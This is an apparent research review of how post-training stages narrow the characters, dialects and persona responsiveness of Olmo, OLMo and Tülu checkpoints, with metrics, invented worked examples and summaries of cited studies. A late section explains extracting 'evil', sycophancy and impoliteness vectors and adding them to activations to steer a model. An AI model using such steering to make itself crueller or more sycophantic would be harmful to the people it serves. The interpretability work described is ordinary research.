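$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big)$$

Ecologists use the same formula to count species while giving little weight to rare ones. The result is 1 if one persona writes every reply and 4 if four personas write a quarter of the replies each. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 2.56, which means the replies are as unpredictable as an even split between about two and a half personas. The maximum is the length of the persona list, so scores from lists of five and fifty personas shouldn't be compared directly.

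The researcher can compute the persona shares separately for each prompt or pool all the replies first. Suppose a model always answers maths questions as a tutor and party questions as a joker, and half the prompts are of each type. The effective number of personas is 1 for each prompt but 2 for the pooled replies. The pooled entropy equals the average entropy within prompts plus the mutual information between prompt and persona, which measures how much the model changes character to suit the question. A drop in the pooled figure could mean less variety on each question or less adaptation between questions, and reporting the within-prompt figure alongside it shows which.

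When there are few replies, the per-prompt version underestimates entropy, by roughly $(K-1)/2n$ on average for $K$ personas and $n$ replies. With four personas and 16 replies, a model that uses all four equally scores about 3.6 instead of 4, so every checkpoint needs the same number of replies.

The effective number also doesn't depend on which persona dominates. If a stage swapped a 70% tutor for a 70% joker, it would stay at 2.56 although the model's default character had changed completely. Kumar and colleagues therefore also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares $p$ and $q$ through their average $m$:

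$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 0.69 for shares with no overlap. The swap from tutor to joker scores 0.25.

### A lineage with four characters

In this invented lineage, every reply to a neutral prompt comes from one of four characters. The last column gives the success rate, also invented, for prompts that ask for a particular character.

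| Checkpoint | Tutor | Joker | Cynic | Clerk | Effective number | Its logarithm | Success on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.00 | 1.386 | 0.9 |
| SFT | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.940 | 0.9 |
| DPO | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.34 | 0.293 | 0.6 |
| RL | 91% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1.49 | 0.401 | 0.6 |

The change at each stage is the checkpoint's logarithm minus its parent's. That gives −0.446 for SFT, −0.647 for DPO and +0.108 for RL. They add up to −0.985, which is exactly the change from Base to the final model, because every intermediate checkpoint appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

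$$\ln\frac{N_{\text{RL}}}{N_{\text{base}}} = \ln\frac{N_{\text{SFT}}}{N_{\text{base}}} + \ln\frac{N_{\text{DPO}}}{N_{\text{SFT}}} + \ln\frac{N_{\text{RL}}}{N_{\text{DPO}}}$$

The percentage changes from each stage can't be added to get the total change, because each is relative to the stage before. SFT cut the effective number by 36%, DPO cut it by 48% and RL raised it by 11%. The total cut is 63%, not the 73% that adding them gives.

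Plain differences do add up, but they rank the stages differently from the logarithmic scale. SFT removed 1.44 effective personas and DPO removed 1.22, so SFT did more of the narrowing by plain differences. DPO did more on the logarithmic scale because it removed nearly half of what was left. Karouzos and his co-authors use plain differences, expressing each stage's loss as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Both scales are legitimate, but a claim that "most of the narrowing happened at SFT" is ambiguous unless the researcher names the scale.

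Steerability changed differently from the default range of characters. After SFT, the model was a tutor by default but still played the requested character nine times out of ten. DPO narrowed the default range further and lowered the success rate to six times out of ten. RL then widened the default range a little but did not restore any steerability.

If a quarter of the requests are for the tutor, the default persona, and the model always succeeds at those, an overall drop from 0.9 to 0.6 means its success rate on the other three characters fell from 87% to 47%. Requests for the default persona should therefore have their own column.

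With 100 independent replies per checkpoint, the small recovery at RL could be noise, because the standard error of the difference in logarithms would be about 0.13, larger than the rise itself. With 1,000 replies, the standard error would be about 0.04, and the rise would be fairly convincing. But replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 replies to 60 prompts carry less information than 1,000 replies to 1,000 prompts. Kumar and colleagues handle this with a bootstrap. They redraw the set of situations at random 2,000 times, use the same draw for every checkpoint, and measure how much the result varies.

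### Prompt format

Post-trained models are trained to use a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's own. A base model has no chat template, and if a researcher applies one anyway, the model may treat the markers as stray text or go on to write the user's next message. Its prompt needs to make sense as a document. Kumar and colleagues gave their base model an instruction followed by "Question:" and "Answer:", and gave the later checkpoints the same instruction through their chat templates.

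The comparison between Base and SFT then mixes two changes, new weights and a new format, and the format can bias the result in either direction. A question-and-answer layout resembles a help page, so it may pull a base model towards a helpful voice and hide some of its range. The chat template may also cause some of the narrowing itself, and Karouzos and his co-authors cite earlier work that found templates reduce diversity.

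Running the post-trained checkpoints in both formats separates the effect of training from the effect of the format. Suppose the SFT checkpoint scores 2.56 with its chat template and 3.20 with the plain layout. Half of the 0.446 drop then appears with the format held constant, and the other half appears only with the template. This split is approximate because the plain layout is unfamiliar to a chat model. Trying several layouts on the base model also helps, since a single opening line can change which character answers.

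### Sampling settings

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature favours likely tokens more strongly.

Sampling every checkpoint at the same low temperature still distorts the comparison between them. Suppose each of the four characters always begins with its own distinct word, so that the shares in the table are also the probabilities of those words. At $T = 0.6$ the base model still splits its replies evenly, but in the SFT checkpoint the tutor's share rises from 70% to 90% and the effective number falls from 2.56 to 1.57, so the low temperature exaggerates the effect of SFT.

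Top-p sampling can be worse because it discards the least likely tokens. At a setting of 0.95, it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. In the DPO checkpoint, that set contains only the tokens for the tutor and one other character, so the remaining two can never appear.

Karouzos and his co-authors sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, although Ai2 recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Base. They also ran Base at its recommended settings and found that their own settings had lowered its diversity by 11% on average. Diversity fell by 62% between Base and Think-SFT, so the low temperature used for Base can't explain much of that gap. However, they checked only Base, and in the example above the post-trained checkpoints are the ones that low temperature distorts. It is safer to also run every checkpoint at a temperature of 1 with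 no top-p cut, which samples from the probabilities the model learned.

### Incoherent replies and wrong answers

Base models ramble, repeat themselves and drift off the question, and a judge that has to pick a persona for every reply will pick one for these replies too. For example, a base model's coherent replies might split 70/10/10/10, like the SFT checkpoint's, while 40% of all its replies are nonsense. If the judge spreads the nonsense evenly over the four characters, the effective number of characters is 3.39. Training that only taught this model to write coherently would lower it to 2.56, which would look like a loss of characters.

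The remedy is to label such replies "no recognisable persona", report their rate separately, and exclude them from the shares. This can discard a few genuine characters who happen to be confused or drunk, but that seems a small loss. Contradictory opinions are harder to handle. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested moral and political topics, Karouzos and his co-authors found that Think's replies often contradicted one another, and they could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or failing to keep to one. Asking the same speaker a follow-up question might help, since a character with a view should still hold it in the next reply.

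Wrong answers inflate variety on prompts with a correct answer. In the earlier example, where the tutor is right twice as often as the joker, a 60/40 split between them among all replies is already 75/25 among the correct ones. If a later checkpoint splits 75/25 overall, its effective number falls from 1.96 to 1.75, but the only change may be that it stopped making mistakes.

Post-training can reduce variety by removing wrong replies or by making correct replies more alike. To separate these effects, Karouzos and his co-authors measured variety among all 16 replies and again among only the correct ones. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained among correct replies, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval. Weaker checkpoints give fewer correct replies, and small samples give low estimates of variety. Drawing equal numbers of correct replies from each checkpoint makes the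 estimates comparable. For persona work, it is simpler to rely mostly on prompts with no correct answer.

### The judge model

A judge that mislabels some characters can reverse a result. In the invented lineage, for example, a judge might label the joker, the cynic and the clerk all as "clerk". The base model would then have shares of 25% and 75%, for an effective number of 1.75, and the SFT checkpoint would have 70% and 30%, for 1.84. SFT would appear to widen the range slightly, even though the replies are the same as before.

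Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem. Their effective number fell between Olmo 3 Base and Instruct according to one judge but rose according to two others, partly because those two had put most of the base model's replies into a single category. GPT-5.4-nano, the judge behind most of the main results, matched an author's labels on 73% of replies for comfort against confrontation, but on only 47% for support of the person's judgement. In a test set, it chose the same persona as either of the other judges for only about half of the replies.

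A study should hand-label a sample from every checkpoint, run at least two judges and report the measure for each judge. If human replies serve as a benchmark, the same judge must label them and the model replies. Finer categories make disagreement more likely, so a short list of clearly distinct characters may give more trustworthy results than a long list with subtle distinctions.

Tools that read a model's activations need a similar check at every checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that a classifier fitted to a base model's activations lost about twice as much accuracy during reinforcement learning as one refitted at each step.

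### What earlier stages left behind

The effective number cannot fall below 1. The invented model's is 1.34 after DPO, so any later stage could lower its logarithm by at most 0.293, less than half the drop from DPO. Even if reinforcement learning strongly favored the tutor, its effect would look small here because little variety remained to remove. Karouzos and his co-authors saw this pattern in Olmo 3, where DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had already lost most of its variety at SFT.

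Odds are less sensitive to the starting point. In the reweighting formula, training multiplies the odds of one character against another by exp(β × the gap in reward), whatever the odds were before. In the invented lineage, each stage multiplies the odds of the tutor against the joker by about 7, from 1 to 7 at SFT and from 7 to 47 at DPO. SFT and DPO therefore pushed almost equally hard, and DPO produced the larger proportional drop only because SFT had already tilted the model. The same push applied directly to the base model would have taken it from 4.00 to 2.60, a cut of 35% instead of 48%.

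Odds become very noisy when a character writes only a handful of replies. In 1,000 replies from the DPO checkpoint, for example, the joker would write about 20. Odds are still worth reporting next to the effective number wherever the counts are large enough.

### The effect of a recipe and the effect of a method

The table shows that the model's range halves across the DPO stage, but it doesn't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of the data. A stage can be treated as a function $T$ that takes a method $m$, a dataset $D$ and a starting checkpoint $\theta$ and returns a new checkpoint. The table compares $\theta$ with $T(\text{DPO}, D, \theta)$. Isolating the effect of DPO would require comparing $T(\text{DPO}, D, \theta)$ with $T(m', D, \theta)$, where $m'$ is another method applied to the same data and starting checkpoint. Releases normally don't include this second model.

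A difference between two released checkpoints reflects the whole training recipe, which includes the data, the objective, the starting point, learning rates, the number of steps, and any choice among candidates by benchmark score or staff preference. Ravulapalli and Chadha, who compared OLMo 2's checkpoints after each stage, call such comparisons observational contrasts. Kumar and colleagues list the same limitation for their own comparisons.

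Olmo 3's two long branches, Think and Instruct, went through the same three methods but lost variety at different stages, so the name of a method is evidently a poor guide to its effect. Karouzos and his co-authors conclude that the composition of the training data determines the collapse. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't establish it. As they acknowledge, Instruct's SFT differed from Think's in both its data and its starting checkpoint, so either could be responsible. In places they say more carefully that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with the data.

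The bootstrap shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, but not how much it depends on the training run. Each released checkpoint comes from a single run of one recipe, and a second run with another random seed might have given a different result.

An observation about a training recipe can still help someone find out when Olmo 3 Think acquired its default character, because it suggests which dataset to read. It is a weak basis for predicting what DPO will do to another company's model. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on the same Qwen replies with SFT and with DPO and compared benchmark scores, which is the right kind of design. Doing the same for personas means retraining from a released checkpoint with one ingredient changed, ideally with several random seeds for each version.

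## Replies at each stage when the user calls for another voice

Neutral prompts show only a model's default character. To find out which other voices have survived post-training, researchers have to prompt for each one, either by asking for it outright or by writing in it to invite a similar reply. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on ten open model lineages in *Answering in the User's Variety*, using varieties of English as the voices.

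### Writing to the model in another variety of English

The researchers wrote 287 requests for advice, explanations, creative writing and similar help, and put each into six varieties: British English, Australian English, African American English (AAE), Appalachian English, Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish) and Nigerian Pidgin. Each request also had a version with the same content in Standard American English. In one pair, the AAE user mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", and the Standard American English version has "keeps". If a model answers the two versions differently over many samples, the variety must be the reason.

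The lineages are OLMo 2 at four sizes, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B, Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 2 at two sizes, and Zephyr. A program counted the features of each variety in the replies, such as "ain't" and "y'all" for AAE, and the places where the standard form appeared instead. The density $D_v$ of a text is the number of features divided by the sum of the two counts. The program skipped quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request, because a model that repeated the user's words would otherwise seem to have adopted the dialect.

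The convergence ratio compares the gap between the replies with the gap between the requests, using average densities:

$$\mathrm{CR}_v = \frac{D_v(\text{replies to } v) - D_v(\text{replies to the twins})}{D_v(\text{requests in } v) - D_v(\text{the twins})}$$

Suppose the AAE requests use AAE forms in 40% of the possible places and their twins use none. If the replies to the AAE requests use them in 10% of places and the replies to the twins in 2%, the ratio is 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the user's variety makes no difference. Many replies contain few words that British and American writers spell differently, so Kou and colleagues measured spelling in features per 100 words instead of densities.

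These are the ratios for British spelling:

| Lineage | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

In OLMo 2 7B, SFT removed about 30% of the base model's tendency to follow British spelling, and DPO removed about half of what remained. RLVR made no real difference, which makes sense because OLMo 2's RLVR rewards correct maths answers, and British spelling doesn't make an answer wrong. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the whole loss came at SFT. For both Olmo 3 models, the SFT column probably covers Think's SFT as well as Instruct's.

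The scores in the Base column can depend on the prompt format. The base models received the requests in three layouts: as raw text to continue, in the later checkpoints' chat template, and as a transcript of a conversation with "a helpful assistant". For British spelling, OLMo 2 7B Base scored between 0.136 and 0.174 in all three, so the drop to 0.120 at SFT doesn't depend on the layout. For informal writing, Base scored 0.413 in the chat template and 0.023 in the transcript, against 0.039 after SFT, so SFT made the model either much less responsive to informal users or slightly more, depending on the layout. Measurements of DPO's effect avoid this problem because the checkpoints before and after it use the same template. DPO lowered the informal ratio on all ten lineages and the spelling ratio on nine.

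The models mirrored AAE only weakly before post-training. On the constructed requests, OLMo 2 7B Base never scored above 0.022. On 225 real AAE tweets, each paired with a Standard English translation, it scored 0.150 in the chat template and 0.080 on raw text, but only 0.003 in the transcript. After DPO it scored 0.009. So the base model picked up the voice quite readily in some settings, and post-training removed nearly all of this mirroring. Kou and colleagues had decided in advance to count the loss only if the DPO checkpoint scored below Base in every layout, and only OLMo 2 13B met that standard.

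### The same voice on request

Next, an instruction stated that the user wrote in AAE and asked for a reply in the same variety. Kou and colleagues compared the rate of each AAE feature in the replies with its rate in real AAE tweets, capped each result at 1, and averaged them. They did the same for Singlish, using text messages from Singapore. These are the scores after DPO:

| Checkpoint | AAE by default | AAE on request | Singlish by default | Singlish on request |
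|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.009 | 0.567 | 0.002 | 0.288 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.009 | 0.588 | 0.007 | 0.251 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.015 | 0.411 | 0.006 | 0.391 |

OLMo 2 7B could still write AAE, though this was not evident from its default replies. It scored about sixty times higher for AAE when the prompt asked for it.

The AAE scores include a correction for false detections, based on a small sample that a panel checked by hand. Nobody checked the Singlish score this way. In OLMo 2 7B, only three of the five AAE features reached half their real-world rate, so the model may be overusing a few familiar markers. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking for a dialect led to more stereotyping, and they treat the score as a measure of ability, not quality. Their table covers only DPO checkpoints. It shows that much of the ability survived, but measuring how much each stage removed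 would require running the same test on the base and SFT models.

Vaguer prompts had much less effect. When the instruction was only to match the user's style, the convergence ratio of OLMo 2 7B after DPO rose from 0.058 to 0.104 for British spelling and from 0.001 to 0.003 for AAE. When the prompt described the model as an assistant from the user's community, the figures were 0.136 and 0.008. The test can't show that the model failed to adopt the persona, because the Standard English twins came with the same persona prompt and the ratio counts only the difference between the two sets of replies. A model that adopted the persona completely and used AAE with everyone would score 0.

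### What a training stage favours

Two models that answer everyone in Standard English may have learned different preferences. To look for these, Kou and colleagues took the SFT model's reply to a Standard English request, $y_{\text{std}}$, and made a second version, $y_v$, that differed only in its dialect features. They then measured how much a training stage changed the probability of each version, per token:

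$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}$$

This has the same form as the reward that DPO implies, apart from the division by length, $|y|$, and a constant factor. The "matching bonus" compares the change for a dialect user with the change for a Standard English user:

$$\mathrm{MB}_v = \big[\hat r(x_v,y_v)-\hat r(x_v,y_{\text{std}})\big] - \big[\hat r(x_{\text{std}},y_v)-\hat r(x_{\text{std}},y_{\text{std}})\big]$$

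Subtracting the change for the Standard English user removes any general shift towards or away from dialect. A negative bonus means the stage moved the model away from matching this kind of user in particular.

For AAE, the bonus at the DPO stage was negative on nine of the ten lineages. On OLMo 2 7B it was −0.018 per token. Over a 100-token reply, that cuts the odds of the AAE version to about a sixth, relative to the change for a Standard English user. The bonus for British spelling on the same model was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

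Kou and colleagues conclude that DPO favours matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish. They found this gap on all ten lineages after adjusting for the length of each reply and how likely it already was. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they added the adjusted comparison after registering their plan, and the statistical model they had planned gave a clear result on only two lineages. Without the adjustment, OLMo 2 32B shows the opposite gap, because its DPO stage strongly favoured any reply that was unlikely under the SFT model. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so social prestige may not explain the gap.

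The diagnostic would be useful for characters too. A researcher could write the same answer as the tutor and as the joker, then measure how each stage changed the probability of both versions. This requires no sampling, so it would work even for a character that now appears in one reply in 33,000. Both versions would need careful writing, since a clumsy joke would be unlikely for reasons unrelated to the character.

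### Adding dialect to the preference data

DPO made replies more standard, although its data contained hardly any dialect. The program flagged AAE or Singlish in 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo 2 7B's preference data. The true share is probably lower, because most similar hits the panel checked in real chat logs were false positives. The standard voice therefore seems to come from general chat data rather than from examples that penalise dialect.

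Kou and colleagues then tested whether different preference pairs could bring the other voices back. They reran DPO from the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, using Ai2's recipe and 120,000 of its pairs, and added pairs in which the preferred reply was an AAE or Singlish version of the rejected one. The mismatch between this model's SFT and base checkpoints doesn't affect the rerun, which never uses the base. They left some dialect features out of the new pairs to see whether the effect would spread to those features.

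Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on the left-out features. With 60,000 added pairs, a third of the total, convergence on those features rose by 0.023 to 0.090 in all four training runs. As side effects, users who wrote in Standard English began to receive dialect, and the Singlish replies contained up to nine times as many of the trained features as the user's message.

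A better set of pairs fixed part of this. Some pairs ranked a reply with about as much dialect as the user's above a standard reply, some ranked that same reply above an exaggerated one, and some, for Standard English users, ranked the standard reply above the exaggerated one. Convergence on the left-out features rose by 0.173, and replies to Standard English users contained almost no dialect. Without the pairs for Standard English users, the gain fell to 0.008. Running SFT on the dialect replies before an ordinary DPO run produced no gain.

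This suggests that a developer who wants a model to change its voice to suit the context should reward the voice in one context and penalise it in another, and that showing the model examples may not be enough. I would not rely on this heavily, because the method failed three of its five pre-registered criteria, including following a user's request to answer in Standard English, and gained only 0.017 on Qwen3-8B.

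### How far dialect can stand in for character

Dialect is a convenient voice to test because a program can count uses of "ain't", so no judge model has to decide what kind of person is speaking. But dialect is only a small part of a persona, since a model can write "y'all" and still give the same cautious, numbered advice as before.

Mirroring the user's style is also a different skill from playing a character. These tests reward a model for sounding like the user, but a model playing a sulky teenager should stay sulky even when the user writes politely.

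The dialect results show that a way of speaking can vanish from default replies and still be available on request. A selfish or dishonest character may be much harder to recover. Post-training data contain very little about dialect, but they contain many examples of generous, honest and helpful behavior, which train the model directly away from such a character.

### Inability and refusal

When a user asks for a pushy salesman and gets the usual assistant, the model may no longer be able to write the salesman, or it may be able to but not do so. The recognition test that Dierking and colleagues used can distinguish these cases, here by asking the model which of two replies the salesman would give. If the model picks the right one but still doesn't write him when asked, the ability is probably intact.

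The rate at which a model refuses harmful requests is a poor proxy for its persona range. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints. They found that the rate of unsafe replies on one benchmark fell from 39.0% for Base to 8.9% for Think-SFT and 3.0% for Instruct-SFT, then rose at DPO and ended at 3.9% for the final Instruct model. Instruct therefore gave more unsafe replies at the same stage where Karouzos and colleagues found it losing much of its variety.

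### Persona prompts with two possible answers

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a persona test across released stages. Each prompt gives a one-line description of a person and a situation, and the model chooses between two responses. The descriptions vary one attribute at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and cover 57 attributes. The models include OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at the base, SFT and DPO stages. The prompts used the same plain-text layout for all checkpoints, which avoids the format problem in the dialect study.

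The effect of an attribute is the change it causes in the log odds of one answer. For example, if describing someone as a risk-taker raises the probability that they leave a steady job for a start-up from 50% to 73%, the effect is 1.

In Olmo 3, persona descriptions usually changed the answers more after post-training than before it. SFT increased the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, although the effect of the person's gender shrank in all three question types. DPO then made the effects about 1.8 times as large overall. In the example, that would take the risk-taker from 73% to 86%.

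SFT changed the attributes' effects unevenly. Scaling all of the base model's effects by a single multiplier reduced the error in predicting the SFT model's effects by only about 3%, compared with assuming no change. At DPO, a single multiplier reduced the error by about 73%. So DPO mostly amplified the SFT model's existing responses to personas, while SFT changed which attributes mattered.

These larger effects may not mean that the model's range widened, because a model that merely became more confident about everything would also show them. Choosing between two supplied answers also doesn't require the model to write in anyone's voice. Nor do larger effects necessarily make the portrayals more accurate. In a separate comparison with human surveys, Zhou and colleagues found that the trained checkpoint always responded more strongly to personas but sometimes matched real people less well.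 Adjusting the model's confidence reversed most of that decline, but the model still ranked some groups in the wrong order.

Their results suggest that a model still responds to who it is supposed to be after ordinary post-training, at least when the task is this simple. The results also give a reason not to generalise from one model family. When they used one model's pattern of changes to predict another's, it did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases.

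*AntiPaSTO* (2026) also compares Olmo 3 7B checkpoints, but it studies steering a model towards honesty through its internal representations, so it provides little evidence about prompts. The steering score fell at DPO in both the Think and Instruct branches. Reinforcement learning then raised it from 1.2 to 6.4 in Think and lowered it from 0.6 to 0.3 in Instruct.

### Role-play with the finished model

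In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran several role-play tests on Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, but only on the finished version. The model solved 89% of school-level maths problems when the prompt described a student who was good at maths and 19% when it described a weak student, so it played the part fairly well. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B still solved 91% as the weak student. Olmo did worse at writing as someone of a given age, missing the intended reading level by about three school grades.

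They also tried to strengthen the requested character without retraining. At each token, they computed the model's scores for every possible next token (its logits, $z$) twice, once with the persona prompt and once with a default assistant prompt, and exaggerated the difference:

$$z = z_{\text{persona}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{persona}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary sampling from the persona prompt. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy when playing the weak student fell from 91% to 31.5% at α = 1 and to 11% at α = 2.

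Amplifying the difference can show whether a model has lost a character or only expresses it faintly. If amplification brings out the weak student, the model must still represent something about how he would answer. But too much amplification also damages the model. At α = 2, Qwen's accuracy as the strong student fell from 92.5% to 75.5%, so some of the weak student's mistakes probably came from this damage rather than from the character.

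Dong and her co-authors report Olmo figures only from the end of training, so their results can't show whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning made the model better or worse at playing a weak student. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) links RLVR to weaker role-play, but in other model families.

### The missing experiment

Many role-play benchmarks exist. CharacterBench, for example, has 22,859 samples covering 3,956 characters and scores eleven qualities, including personality and emotional expression, according to *Character-R1* (2026). But researchers do not appear to have run it or any similar benchmark on successive OLMo or Tülu checkpoints.

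An experiment could use five Olmo 3 7B checkpoints: Base, Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and the final Instruct model. Forty characters would be enough to start with. Ten could be close to the default assistant, like a patient nurse, and ten could differ mainly in manner, like a gruff mechanic. Ten more could hold different values, like a miser, and the last ten could know much less than the model, like a six-year-old. Each checkpoint would play each character in ten conversations of five questions. A short description and some sample dialogue would introduce the character, so that the base model could continue the text. All five checkpoints would use the same plain layout, and the post-trained ones would repeat the test in their chat template.

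A judge model that doesn't know which checkpoint it is reading would try to pick the character from a list of ten, one of them the default assistant. Choosing the assistant would show that the model had slipped back into its usual voice. People would need to label a sample from every checkpoint to check the judge. The researchers would also run the recognition test and count open refusals, which together would separate the possible causes of a failure:

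| Plays the character | Recognises the character's replies | Openly declines | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The character is available on request |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model is refusing |
| No | Yes | No | The default voice is overriding the request |
| No | No | No | The model has lost the character |

In the third case, a natural follow-up would be to amplify the persona prompt, as Dong and her co-authors did. Incoherent replies from the base model would need a separate count.

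This gives 400 conversations per checkpoint. If they were independent, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% would be about four standard errors and easy to detect. Conversations with the same character aren't independent, so the analysis should resample whole characters and might need more than forty of them.

If the released Instruct-DPO checkpoint is the final model's parent, the last comparison would show whether the model got worse at role-play during the stage for which Ai2 capped the role-play prompts. If it did, rerunning that stage without the cap could show whether the missing prompts caused the decline.

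## Measurements inside the model at each stage

A model's replies show which characters it plays. When the weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation behind those replies. For every token, each layer receives a long list of numbers, called activations, and adds its own result before passing the list on. If the activations behind rude replies differ consistently from those behind polite ones, researchers can measure rudeness inside each checkpoint and induce it by changing the activations.

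### Extracting a persona vector and steering with it

A persona vector is the direction in which a model's activations shift when it expresses a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted such vectors from Olmo 3 7B. They adapted a method for chat models to work on base models too, which don't reliably follow an instruction to be cruel. They gave the model a description of a man called Alex and the opening of a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, and let it continue the text. The description said either that Alex wants to harm people or that he wants to help them. A judge model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and they kept those that scored above 50 on both.

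They then averaged the activations at one layer over the tokens the model had written, separately for the two versions of Alex. The vector is the difference between the averages:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\tau,l} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}_{\tau,l} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}_{\tau,l}$$

Here τ is the trait, $l$ is the layer, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ is the average for replies that show the trait, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ is the average for replies that show its opposite. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as the wallet. Suppose each token had two numbers instead of thousands. If the cruel replies averaged (3, 1) and the kind ones (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0), and only the first number would indicate cruelty.

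To steer a model, researchers add the vector to its activations while it writes:

$$\mathbf{h}_l \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_l + c\,\mu_l\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\tau,l}}{\|\mathbf{v}_{\tau,l}\|}$$

Dividing the vector by its length leaves only its direction. The number $\mu_l$ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered, so $c$ sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of that average. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mostly used values of $c$ around 0.5, which is a large addition. In the two-number example, with $\mu_l = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, steering adds (5, 0) to the activation at every token the model writes.

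The later layers then work with the altered activations, so if the replies become crueller, those layers must be responding to that direction. A correlation between activations and cruelty would not establish this. The researchers measured the steering effect as the rise in the judge's trait score on 20 neutral situations, each continued ten times. As controls, they steered equally strongly in random directions and along vectors computed after shuffling the labels on the replies. These controls had little effect, and the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much.

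### Four traits during pretraining

The team took 17 checkpoints from Olmo 3 7B's pretraining and midtraining, from 4 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and tested four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. At 4 billion tokens the model wrote incoherent text, so the team could not extract trait vectors. At about 13 billion tokens, 0.22% of the way through, the vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness already raised that checkpoint's trait scores by 10, 12 and 17 points. The humour vector emerged later and never added more than 9 points. The method needs coherent text, so the traits may have formed earlier than it could detect.

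This is good evidence for the persona selection model's premise that pretraining, not post-training, first creates these traits. The team's further claim, that the early vectors still steer the finished chat model, is true only of some traits. These are the effects on Olmo 3 7B Instruct of vectors from four points in pretraining:

| Trait | 13 billion tokens | 210 billion | 3 trillion | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
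| Evil | 0.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| Sycophancy | 4.7 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 7.1 |
| Impoliteness | 0.8 | −0.1 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| Humour | no vector | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The earliest sycophancy vector has about two-thirds of the effect of the last one. The earliest evil vector shifts the finished model by 0.1 points out of 100. This shift is statistically significant, presumably because it is consistent across prompts, but it is too small for a reader to notice. No impoliteness vector from the first 1.2 trillion tokens of training has a significant effect on the finished model.

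The directions themselves changed, mostly early on, and settled towards the end. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for unrelated ones. The earliest usable vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0, so the early vectors did contain part of the final direction, but a push along them was mostly in other directions.

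The vector for a trait also depends on how it is extracted. For the evil trait, the team extracted vectors from descriptions, from dialogues in which Alex speaks next, and from short stories. All of these vectors steered the model, including on prompts in the other formats, but the similarity between any two was below 0.5. The vector from descriptions made the model more likely to attack people who had challenged it, while the one from dialogues produced very little sadism. A study across stages therefore needs to extract its vectors the same way every time.

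### From the base model to the finished assistant

For post-training, the team used the Instruct branch at 7B and measured steering in two ways. They extracted a fresh vector from each checkpoint and used it to steer that same checkpoint, and they also steered the later checkpoints with vectors from the base model. The table gives both, using the vector from the last base checkpoint:

| Trait | Vector from | Base | SFT | DPO | Finished |
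|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | each checkpoint | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Evil | Base | 16.5 | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 |
| Sycophancy | each checkpoint | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Sycophancy | Base | 16.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Impoliteness | each checkpoint | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
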